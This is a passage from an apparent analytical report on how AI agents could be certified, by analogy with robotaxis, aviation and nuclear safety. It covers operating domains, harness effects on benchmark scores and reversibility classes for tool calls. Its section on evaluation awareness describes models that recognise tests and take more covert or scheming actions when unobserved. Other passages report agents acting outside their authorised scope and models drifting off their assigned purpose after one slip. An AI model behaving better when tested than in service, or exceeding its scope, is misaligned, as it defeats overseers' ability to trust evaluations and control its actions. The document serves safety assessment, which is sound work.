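All of this treats F as a single number, but F is an average over the miles the fleet drove, and some miles are far more dangerous than others. It therefore predicts the death rate in service only if the miles driven in service have a similar mix of easy and demanding conditions. The University of Michigan's Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2015) found that self-driving cars in the early data had avoided snowy areas and generally driven in less demanding conditions, so their exposure was not representative of ordinary driving. Even so, they had a higher crash rate per million miles than conventional cars, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

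The human benchmark also has to match the operating domain. Kalra and Paddock used the overall US death rate because they were assessing cars that could drive anywhere, and they noted that other forms of autonomy would need other human benchmarks. A robotaxi in a city centre should be compared with human drivers on the same streets in the same weather. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile, so excluding them from the benchmark lowers the human death rate and increases the miles a self-driving fleet must drive to show that it matches that rate.

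An operating domain keeps this problem manageable. The robotaxi's mix of situations can still change, for instance if more people start taking taxis at night, but it cannot include snow or motorways unless the company extends the domain. The company knows when it does that, so it can test again first.

### The same agent with a different mix of tasks

For an agent, the mix can change much further. Take an invented agent that fails on 0.01% of routine tasks and on 5% of unusual ones. Its overall failure rate is each rate multiplied by the share of tasks it applies to, added together:

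| Mix of tasks | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 10% unusual | 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% | 0.51% |
| 50% routine, 50% unusual | 0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 5% | 2.5% |

The rate rises almost fivefold even though the agent has not changed. Almost all the failures come from unusual tasks, so making the agent perfect at routine work would barely lower either figure.

A test can badly mislead a certifier if its mix of routine and unusual tasks differs from the mix in service. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails at most 0.5% of the time, the certifier needs 3/0.005 = 600 tasks without a failure. Suppose that half the tasks in service are unusual and the agent fails 2.5% of tasks overall. If the test had the same mix, the agent would have about one chance in four million of passing. If only 1% of the test tasks were unusual, the agent would fail 0.06% of the tasks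 on average and have about a 70% chance of passing the test.

Users of a general-purpose agent decide its mix of tasks, and they can change that mix without telling anyone. Good performance on easy tasks may lead them to assign harder ones. For example, a firm might buy an agent for expense reports, find that it works well, and then hand it supplier contracts.

A certifier can make a certificate less dependent on the mix of tasks by testing each class separately and recalculating the overall rate whenever the mix changes. It can also require the agent to meet the limit in every class, because the overall rate can never exceed the highest class rate. At 600 failure-free tasks per class, a thousand classes would take 600,000 tasks, but software can repeat a task far more cheaply than a fleet can drive a mile, provided there is a reliable way to grade the results. Both approaches need a list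 of classes that covers what users will request, and the failure rate within each class has to be reasonably uniform. A catch-all class called "unusual" would not work, because the mix inside it could change too. The certifier would therefore need a description of the agent's domain, just as it does for the taxi.

### Describing an agent's domain

A builder might intend an agent with a web browser and a shell (a program that runs typed commands) for "office work". An outsider could not apply that description consistently, because it is unclear whether it covers choosing a pension provider or reviewing a lease. J3016 avoids this problem at Level 5 by referring to whatever a typically skilled driver could manage. The equivalent for an agent might be anything a competent office worker could do at a computer, but accountants and lawyers don't share one set of skills as drivers roughly do.

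The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no accepted framework for stating where an agent's competence ends. One research group calls an agent generalizable because it can pick up, place, open and close objects in various indoor settings, another because it can do similar tasks both indoors and outdoors, and a third because it can do web tasks across travel, shopping and information services. Zhang and colleagues suggest a tree of domains and tasks, which could start from an official classification of industries and branch down to entries such as "web-based, travel, ticket booking". A developer could then claim, for example, that an agent completes bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help.

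A tree like this would give a certifier the classes it needs, but many requests belong to several branches. Booking a team's trip within a budget, for example, involves travel, accounting and perhaps a colleague's medical needs. Difficulty also depends on details that a category leaves out, such as whether the airline has just cancelled the flight.

Khlaaf's (2023) report for the security firm Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the most direct proposal to extend the ODD to AI systems in general. She argues that a general model has so many applications that its risks are "intractable" to evaluate without a defined domain. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no approval for a generic vehicle. In her view, presuming that evaluators must first assess a general model for every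 conceivable task would be as unproductive as trying to certify a generic vehicle. She argues that they should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately.

Her domain has five categories:

- the application, such as health, finance or law
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model, and the exact role of any human in the loop
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data, the source code or the interface
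- protected characteristics, such as race, disability or age
- assets that could suffer, such as data, money or computing equipment

Assessors work through the combinations and record each hazard with an entry in every category. In one of Khlaaf's examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on too few images of darker skin. The application is health, the vector is the training data, the characteristic is race, and the effect is that the classifier is more likely to miss a cancer. Assessors then rate the hazard's severity and likelihood, which are "critical" and "probable" for this example in Khlaaf's template. They choose measures to reduce the risk, rate it again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

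Nobody can say whether a general-purpose agent is safe, but with this approach somebody might be able to say whether it is safe for a named use. The approach also suits agents better than a list of road types would. But Khlaaf's categories serve a different purpose from the conditions in a car's ODD. A car can measure whether it is raining, whereas a list of protected characteristics helps an assessor find hazards but gives the agent nothing to monitor while it runs. Khlaaf also does not cover estimating likelihood, because a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A certifier would therefore still need test evidence with a suitable demand profile. Unless something stops users from making requests outside the assessed uses, the assessment covers only some of what the agent will do.

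More recently, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's ODD as a certified subset of the world states the agent could reach. Three of its dimensions resemble those for cars: the physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and context such as time and occupancy. The other two are governance, meaning who has authorised what, and social norms such as privacy. Before the agent acts, a separate layer estimates the current state and makes a yes-or-no decision about whether it lies inside the ODD. If the state is outside the ODD, none of the later safety guarantees hold, even if the agent is physically able to do the job.

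Inside the domain, the same layer sets the agent's autonomy level, the actions and tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a caregiver sends a robot to check on residents in three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to another room is dim but still within the domain, so the robot may go there at a limited speed. The autonomy level thus depends on the situation, which suits agents better than one fixed grade.

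Bensalem and colleagues argue for this proposal but have not tested it experimentally. Their example is also an easy case, because a robot in a care home can sense light levels and a building manager can mark a room as closed. An agent with a browser would have to establish whether a document is confidential or whether the sender of an email has authority to approve a payment, and these facts may not be recorded anywhere the agent can read. The proposal also leaves open how to maintain the guarantees when conditions drift from those under which the domain was certified.

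### Do models keep to an assigned purpose?

A self-driving taxi can compare its position with a map, but an agent often has no instrument for checking whether a request is part of its job. In many products, the model has to judge this from a description in its prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this in a simple setting, a chat assistant with one assigned purpose.

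The test uses prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human-resources helper. Each prompt sets out the assistant's role, what it may and must not do, a standard reply for requests outside its scope, and some examples. Every model tested plays all 21 assistants and answers three kinds of question. The first is on-topic questions, 50 for each assistant, which three annotators checked. The second is 3,351 plainly off-topic questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The third is the same exam questions, which another language model rewrote to look like the assistant's normal business while still requiring the same answer. With versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, each model receives over 220,000 questions.

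The overall score combines two figures. One is the share of on-topic questions that the model accepts. The other is its refusal rate, which is the plain average of its refusals of plainly off-topic and of disguised questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, so an assistant cannot do well by refusing everything. These are some of the English results, in per cent:

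| Model | Accepts on-topic | Refuses plainly off-topic | Refuses disguised off-topic | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

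In the main comparison, twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, refused on average about 70% of plainly off-topic questions and 26% of disguised ones. The best closed models did far better, but even Claude Opus 4.1 answered nearly 5% of the questions it should have refused.

One mistake also tends to lead to others. Lei and colleagues let models answer a disguised question as the human-resources helper and then continued the conversation. Afterward, Llama-3.3 (70B) refused 3% of disguised questions, down from 69%, and 53% of plainly off-topic ones, down from 99.6%. The taxi has no close parallel, since crossing the fence once does not make it worse at reading its map.

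Small changes in the harness greatly changed which requests the models accepted. Adding a line after each message that referred the model back to its original instructions raised Llama-3.3 (70B)'s overall score from 53.9 to 95.0. But the same line cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of on-topic questions from 96.7% to 56.6%. A certifier would therefore have to test each model with the exact prompts that the product uses.

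These scores are averages that give equal weight to plain and disguised questions, which is itself an assumption about the demand profile. GPT-5 refuses about 81% of off-topic questions with that weighting, but about 98% if only one in a hundred is disguised. The share of disguised questions depends largely on whether someone is trying to mislead the assistant. The test questions are also harmless. Lei and colleagues treat an answer to a forbidden one as a sign that the operator has lost control, but a bank assistant that helps with chemistry homework might still refuse an unauthorised transfer. The test covers only conversation, so it does not show what the same models would do with tools.

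All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement between two older generations. On τ²-Bench, which simulates customer-service jobs, 52% of runs with GPT-4o broke at least one security or safety requirement, compared with 20% with GPT-5. A certifier would probably want a much lower rate. By the 3/F rule, showing that a model answers at most one disguised question in a thousand would take 3,000 refusals in a row.

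A general-purpose agent is a harder case than any of these assistants because its builder has not limited it to one purpose. It would have to recognise when a task is beyond its competence, without a rule in its prompt that defines that limit.

### Permissions and sandboxes as a geofence

In 2026 several developers reported agents acting outside their authorised scope, and OpenAI shelved a planned release partly for this reason, as Reuters reported in September. A natural response is to enforce that scope through the harness instead of the model. The harness can limit the browser to approved websites, cap payments, and run the shell in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the rest of the company's network. Ordinary code checks each action before it happens, so the limits hold even if the model misjudges its task. In this respect a sandbox is like the barriers beside the airport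 shuttle's track.

Hong and colleagues provide evidence that this works for agents with a narrow job. They found that ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%) in three benchmarks, which cover customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. Simple measures were enough for 95% of those 93, such as checking that the passenger who wants to cancel a ticket is the one who holds it. Some of the benchmark software lacked basic checks. In τ²-Bench, for example, an airline agent could cancel a flight that had already flown, because the rule against it appeared only in the prompt.

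When the requirements were only in the prompt, models broke the ones that code could enforce in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more, possibly because a blocked action leads the agent to try something else. The share of rules that code can enforce is less certain than the benefit of enforcing them. It was 82% for customer service but only 60% for medical records, where language models wrote the requirements because the original benchmark had none. The remaining rules required judgement. For example, one airline's rule forbids offering compensation unless a customer "explicitly" requests it, and code cannot easily tell what counts as explicit. A programmer could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but the airline would then turn away customers who used a different word.

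In the same study, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of the 25 for agents with a specific job, five stated general rules that someone could verify. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents did, and most expected the agent to follow common sense without defining it. What companies do in practice may differ from what researchers have written, but the finding fits Hong and colleagues' explanation. They argue that a developer can list rules in advance when the tasks and tools are limited, and that this is far harder when they are not.

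A robotaxi's geofence limits where the car can go and marks the streets where the company has tested it. Because the car does only one task, a test inside the fence is evidence about nearly everything it will do there. An agent's permissions limit what it can reach, often more strictly than a geofence limits a car, but they do little to narrow down which tasks it will attempt within those limits. Permission to send email covers both a meeting reminder and a message that accidentally accepts legal liability. An agent with a shell can write new programs inside its sandbox, so even a short list of tools allows a very wide range of tasks.

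Developers can make an agent's tasks predictable by narrowing its permissions, for example by removing the shell, replacing the browser with a few booking functions and requiring approval for refunds above $50. The restricted agent can have an operating domain much like the taxi's, but it is no longer general-purpose. European carmakers made a similar choice when they accepted a limit of 60 km/h to win approval for their Level 3 systems.

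A certifier could instead certify only the limits on an agent's actions. It could test the harness to verify that the agent cannot make payments or contact websites outside a given list, whatever the user requests. This certification would help a company estimate how much damage the agent could do. Users could not learn from it whether to check the agent's work, whereas a passenger in a Level 4 taxi can rely on the car to drive properly throughout its domain.

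## Capability engineered for one function and general capability

A system's operating domain is where it works and on what, and its function is what its builders made it to do there. The two can vary separately. A translation program may accept any text on any subject, which gives it a very large domain, but it has only one function. A coding agent confined to one company's software has a small domain, but it may repair a bug, rewrite the documentation or delete the tests, depending on what the user types. Safety engineers start from the function because it determines what counts as a failure.

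### From a function to a test

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through the process for a hypothetical aircraft system that would steer a landing aircraft onto the centre line of the runway after touchdown, for instance when the pilot is incapacitated. Engineers at GE companies wrote the report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which has not adopted it as policy.

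Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a small neural network. Each network outputs two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system combines the three pairs of numbers and sends steering commands to the autopilot. From there the engineers proceed in five steps:

1. They consider what would happen if the function were lost, and what would happen if it went wrong without anyone noticing. Here that means no steering or incorrect steering during landing.
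2. They grade the severity. Either failure could make a safe landing impossible, so both are catastrophic, and the system falls under design assurance level A (DAL A), the strictest in aviation.
3. They trace each failure to causes in the parts. Incorrect steering can come from misleading numbers, and those can come from distorted images. A filter in front of each network removes images unlike the training data, so the network then outputs nothing, and missing numbers can contribute to a loss of steering.
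4. They write requirements against the causes. For example, the training images must cover all known variations that could affect the output, other than deliberate attacks. The flight management system must announce a failure when the three pairs of numbers disagree for ten cycles in a row.
5. They test the finished component on data that its developers did not use.

A neural network complicates this because it can give a wrong answer to a normal image it has not seen before, and it has nothing to check the answer against. Engineers also cannot identify parts of a network that no requirement calls for, as they can with ordinary code. Paul and colleagues therefore count a wrong answer as a failure condition if it could lead to a failure at a higher level of the system, and they handle it outside the network, in the flight management system. They can write that rule because the network's function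 determines what its outputs mean.

They considered one version in which a human can override the autopilot and one with no human. They applied level A to both because a failure could be catastrophic in either. In this case, the function and its worst failure determined how much evidence was necessary, and a lower autonomy level did not reduce that amount.

The report does not show that such a system could pass. The network learned from 179,327 flight-simulator images of one runway, all from a camera on the right wing, although the design has three cameras. The rule about disagreement would also miss an error that all three networks share. But the function makes the test results easy to interpret, because every image has a correct answer. A network trained only on afternoon images had an error score of about 3.3 in the afternoon and 69 at night. One trained on all conditions scored about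 16 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in other conditions, so a tester can see that night landings are the weak point.

### What knowing the design adds to testing

Testing alone would take far too long to show that a system meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, so authorities also examine the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how much that examination adds. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without one is only about even.

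Knowledge of the design reduces the testing dramatically. Suppose engineers have examined how a system works and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby report that *n* hours without a failure then support a prediction of another 10*n*. A simple model shows why. If there is a fault after all, let it cause failures at an unknown constant rate λ. After *n* failure-free hours, the chance of 10*n* more is

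(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λn)).

This chance never falls below about 96%, whatever λ is. A fault with a high λ would probably have shown up in the test, and one with a low λ will probably stay hidden for a while longer. Without the engineers' 95% figure, the chance is e^(−10λn), which can be close to zero.

A manufacturer can build evidence of reliability in stages. If a new aircraft type needs to fly about 100,000 hours without failure in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing will support confidence that it can, and the first year's flights will then support confidence in the second year. This reasoning assumes that the future resembles the past, so a software update can undermine it.

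Machine learning lacks the initial 95% because training produces the behaviour, and nobody can yet inspect a large network and give good reasons to believe it contains no dangerous fault. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should put as little trust as possible in the AI component and surround it with simpler components that engineers can verify. Their model is nuclear power, where one system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third, verified to the highest standard, shuts it down. The first two need only be good enough to make shutdowns rare.

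A guard like this must not depend on the same perception as the system it guards. If a car's vision software misses a pedestrian, a safety checker that uses the same list of detected objects will miss the pedestrian too. A guard also needs criteria for which outputs are dangerous, and those criteria require a stated function.

Parts of the report are dated, such as its description of language models as having no model of the world, which many researchers dispute. The argument about testing does not depend on that claim. Even if a model understood the world very well, a certifier would still need reasons to be confident that it has no dangerous faults.

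### No list of functions

A certifier who applied the runway method to a general-purpose agent could not complete the first step, because there is no function whose loss or malfunction they could examine. Bloomfield and Rushby, like Khlaaf, tie hazard analysis to a specific use. A narrow function can also remove hazards. A medical advice system does not need to query its underlying model about how to make chemical weapons, so its builder can make such queries impossible.

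Developers write general principles for their models. One of Anthropic's early principles for Claude was to choose the less harmful of two responses. Such principles apply to every task but don't define a correct result for any. They are also hard for guard software to enforce. For example, it may be unable to tell whether a request to rewrite an essay comes from someone writing in a second language or from a plagiarist.

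Failures that are individually very rare make the problem worse. Bloomfield and Rushby take an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman in which two systems each fail about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers will have seen nearly all its faults and can fix them, while the second's will have seen about 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect language models to resemble the second system.

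*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, attributes much of AI models' general ability to deliberate training on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming. But developers aim for broad skill, and they discover much of what a model can do by trying it out after training.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example of general capability exceeding its testers' expectations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player must work out without instructions. Before releasing it in March 2026, the ARC Prize foundation expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in its best harness, was using fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. It had also invented an algebraic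 shorthand for its notes. Engineers building a component to play these puzzles would have worked towards a target number of moves set in advance.

### One model, two harnesses

Testers may also miss an ability because of the harness, the software they put around the model. OpenAI was puzzled in July 2026 when its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the result to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to keep working out each game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

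OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself. It ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. These are some of the scores on the semi-private games, by how much reasoning the model was set to do:

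| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings, so the fairest comparison is at maximum effort, where it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. The harness still made more difference than the effort setting, since Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with the maximum. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best was 62.7%.

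According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness is for comparing models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A certifier would want the score from whichever harness the customer will use.

Other benchmarks show smaller effects, some of which may be chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved one model's score by four tasks out of 15 on a customer-service test, but chance alone can shift a single run on so few tasks by about two. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree on the ranking of the same models. On a scale where 1 is perfect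 agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Changing the model while keeping the same harness can still double or triple the share of programming problems solved, according to *Position* (2026).

The runway system also depends on the software around its network, which crops each camera image and shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey blocks. Paul and colleagues require identical processing in development, testing and service, because the test results might not hold otherwise. Agents also depend on the software around their models, and in both cases a certifier can deal with this by certifying the whole combination. This takes more work for agents because customers often build their own harnesses, whereas an airline does not rewrite the image processing in its aircraft.

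A new harness can also make a model more capable than its certification tests showed. This is a particular problem for certificates that set an upper limit on autonomy, such as the one Feng and colleagues propose. An agent tested in a harness that discards its reasoning might need a lot of help and therefore receive a low level, but changing two settings might let the same model finish the work alone.

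### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also misleading if a system behaves differently during testing. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

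The result is an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

Every model that judged the records tended to mistake conversations written by Claude models for real use, so part of the result depends on the source of the records. Li and colleagues correct for some of this. A more important limitation is that they asked the models directly. Their study therefore shows that models can often recognise a test, but leaves open whether they consider this unprompted or act differently when they do.

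*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, altered a model's reasoning. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed its thoughts about being tested, and fewer when they inserted such thoughts. The paper also cites work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from one programming benchmark, but in under 1% of the real conversations that users had agreed to share.

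*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work which found that artificially raising or lowering test awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour by amounts and in directions that differed between models. A model might also behave worse in a test because it treats the situation as a simulation with no real consequences. Because the direction of the effect varies, a certifier can't correct for it simply by adding a safety margin.

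Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with invented numbers. A model schemes in 5% of test runs, below the permitted limit of 10%. If being in a test suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in service is 25%. Ten times as many test runs would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Averaging over test-like and realistic conditions would hide the difference between them, because a score of 50% could come from a model that behaves well in every test and never in service, or from one that behaves well half the time in both. The certifier has to measure the two conditions separately, but some tasks exist only as tests and may have no realistic version to compare.

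Some cars have also behaved differently in tests than on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. This software recognised laboratory emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during those tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads.

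In both cases a laboratory test measures the wrong thing, and tests in ordinary conditions help. But Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that made cars behave differently in tests, so investigators could find the code, the company could remove it, and courts could punish those responsible. Training can make a language model behave differently in tests without its developer intending or knowing it, and there is no specific code to remove. A rule against defeat devices would therefore not be enough for agents, since a developer could follow it in good faith and still submit a model that behaves better in tests.

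### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

European law distinguishes specified functions from general capability. The EU AI Act defines an intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the conditions of use that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must identify its risks, reduce them and test the system against its intended purpose.

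The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Providers must document their models, and providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Providers don't have to show that a model does a particular job correctly, because the Act doesn't require a model to have a specific job.

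The law ties a general-purpose model to a specific function when someone puts it to use. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties for it. This rule works well for a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a language model. Its effect is less clear when an office worker tells a general-purpose agent to rank forty applicants. The purpose may last for one conversation, and nobody will have analysed its hazards beforehand.

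### A household robot and an invoice agent

Reid and colleagues single out general-purpose capability as what makes language-model agents different, and point out that self-driving cars and chess engines also act in a loop, observing the results and acting again. The physical systems discussed so far have had specified functions and the digital ones have mostly been general, so the important difference could seem to be between machines and software. Two invented cases test whether it is generality instead.

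The first is a humanoid robot sold for help around the home. The owner gives it spoken instructions, and a general-purpose model plans its movements. Engineers can analyse the hazards of its body without knowing the task. Its arms can hit people, its hands can crush them, and cutting the power while it is walking makes it fall. Engineers can limit its force and speed near people and test those limits.

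The owner then tells the robot to bring her mother's evening tablets. It walks safely across the room, picks up the wrong box with a gentle grip and hands it over. The danger comes from the medicine, so an analysis of the robot's body would not have revealed it. The next instruction might be to heat oil or bathe a baby, and each task has its own hazards. A certifier could vouch for the robot's force limits, as it could for an agent's sandbox, but could not say which household tasks the robot does well. The robot is harder to certify than a digital agent in one respect, because testers can't repeat a bath thousands of times overnight.

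The second case is an agent that only matches invoices. For each invoice, it finds the purchase order and the delivery record, compares the supplier, quantities and prices, and returns one of three answers: match, mismatch, or refer to a clerk. It has no other tools and cannot pay anyone. It runs on the same kind of language model as a general-purpose agent, but the runway method still works for it. If the agent stops, invoices pile up. If it wrongly reports a mismatch, a supplier waits for payment. If it wrongly reports a match, the firm may overpay. This last failure is the worst of the three, and the loss is at most the value of the invoice.

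Ordinary code can reject any output other than the three answers, so the model's other abilities are unlikely to do harm. Code can also recalculate the totals and refuse a match if they differ from the order. But if that check uses figures the model read from the invoice, it has the weakness Bloomfield and Rushby warn about. If the model misreads €1,800 as €1,300 and the order is for €1,300, the code will approve the payment. So a second, different program has to read the amount independently.

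Evaluation awareness is also easier to handle. The firm can run the agent on live invoices while clerks continue to make the decisions, and compare the answers. The input is then the same as in service, so the agent has nothing to recognise as a test. However, by the 3/F rule, showing that the agent passes at most one in a thousand bad invoices requires 3,000 bad invoices without a wrong match, which would take more than six years if the firm receives 2,000 invoices a month and 2% are bad. In practice the firm would test mostly on old or constructed invoices, and use live ones to check that the agent behaves the same way on both.

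The hazard analysis is valid only while the agent's function stays the same. If the firm adds a chat window so that staff can ask the agent about suppliers and have it draft complaints and compare contracts, its answers are no longer limited to three, and the analysis no longer covers most of what it does. This is true even if the model and the documents it reads are unchanged.

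## Fast and irreversible digital actions

The invoice agent's worst mistake costs at most one invoice, because the agent cannot pay anyone. An agent that can pay, delete, publish or send has no such limit. Speed, reversibility and severity are separate properties. Speed is how many actions a system completes in a given time. Reversibility is whether whoever took an action can restore what it changed or compensate for it acceptably. Severity is how much harm the action does. One could argue against certifying agents like vehicles on the grounds that agents act faster than a human can follow and nobody can take their actions back, but this argument conflates the three properties.

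Speed, irreversibility and severity vary independently. A fatal crash takes a second, is irreversible, and is as severe as any harm a certifier has to consider. Deleting a file is just as quick, but anyone with access can restore it if it is under version control. An email that gives the wrong room for a meeting is irreversible once a colleague has read it, but it does little harm. A surgical robot cuts slowly while a surgeon watches, yet no one can exactly undo the cut. Physical systems therefore also take irreversible actions, and software can often recover more easily because it can save a copy of whatever it is about to change. A certifier needs to know which digital actions are irreversible, under what conditions, and how many an agent can complete before anyone intervenes.

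### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November, sort each call that an agent makes to a tool into one of five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Act, then notify the user |
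| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask for each action |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act alone |

The policy column works like an autonomy level for each action instead of the whole agent. The same agent could edit a draft alone but have to ask before changing someone's access rights. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and any unrecognised tool is treated as R4. The scheme covers only calls that succeed as requested, not tool malfunctions.

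Exact restoration, as R1 requires, has three conditions:

1. A complete record of the previous state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made beforehand.
2. Whoever took the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent overwrites the price list on a company's website. If it saved the old list and still has write access, it meets the first two conditions. But if a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, it fails the third, and restoring the list does not cancel the order.

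The same call can therefore belong to different classes in different companies. A company can lower a file edit to R1 by copying the file before every edit, but if the copying fails, the edit returns to its original class. Making a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. A certificate that relied on these classes would have to specify the backups, how long the company keeps them, and who can restore them.

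### One tool in five, or one call in 125

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They placed 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, the irreversible class.

These labels are weak evidence. They are drafts that AI systems helped to write and audit. Sufi alone reviewed a sample of 150 tools, and for 139 of them he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, only 75 received the same rating as in the registry, while 67 were rated higher and six lower. The registry might be too lenient, or the AI system's suggestions might be too cautious, and an independent reviewer would have to determine which.

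The registry's 21.5% is a share of tools, while the 0.8% that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's API sample, such as emails to customers, is a share of calls, so the two figures don't conflict. The registry lists each tool once, classed by its broadest effect, however rarely anyone uses it. If an agent has five tools, one of which sends email, and four of its 500 calls send an email, then 20% of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8% of its calls are.

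The share of an agent's tools that are harmless or exactly reversible is easy to confuse with the share of its calls that are. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the share of tools to derive a minimum number of calls that are neither. For the five-tool agent, its formula gives at least 100 such calls out of 500, but the agent made four. The formula would be right only if the agent used its tools about equally often.

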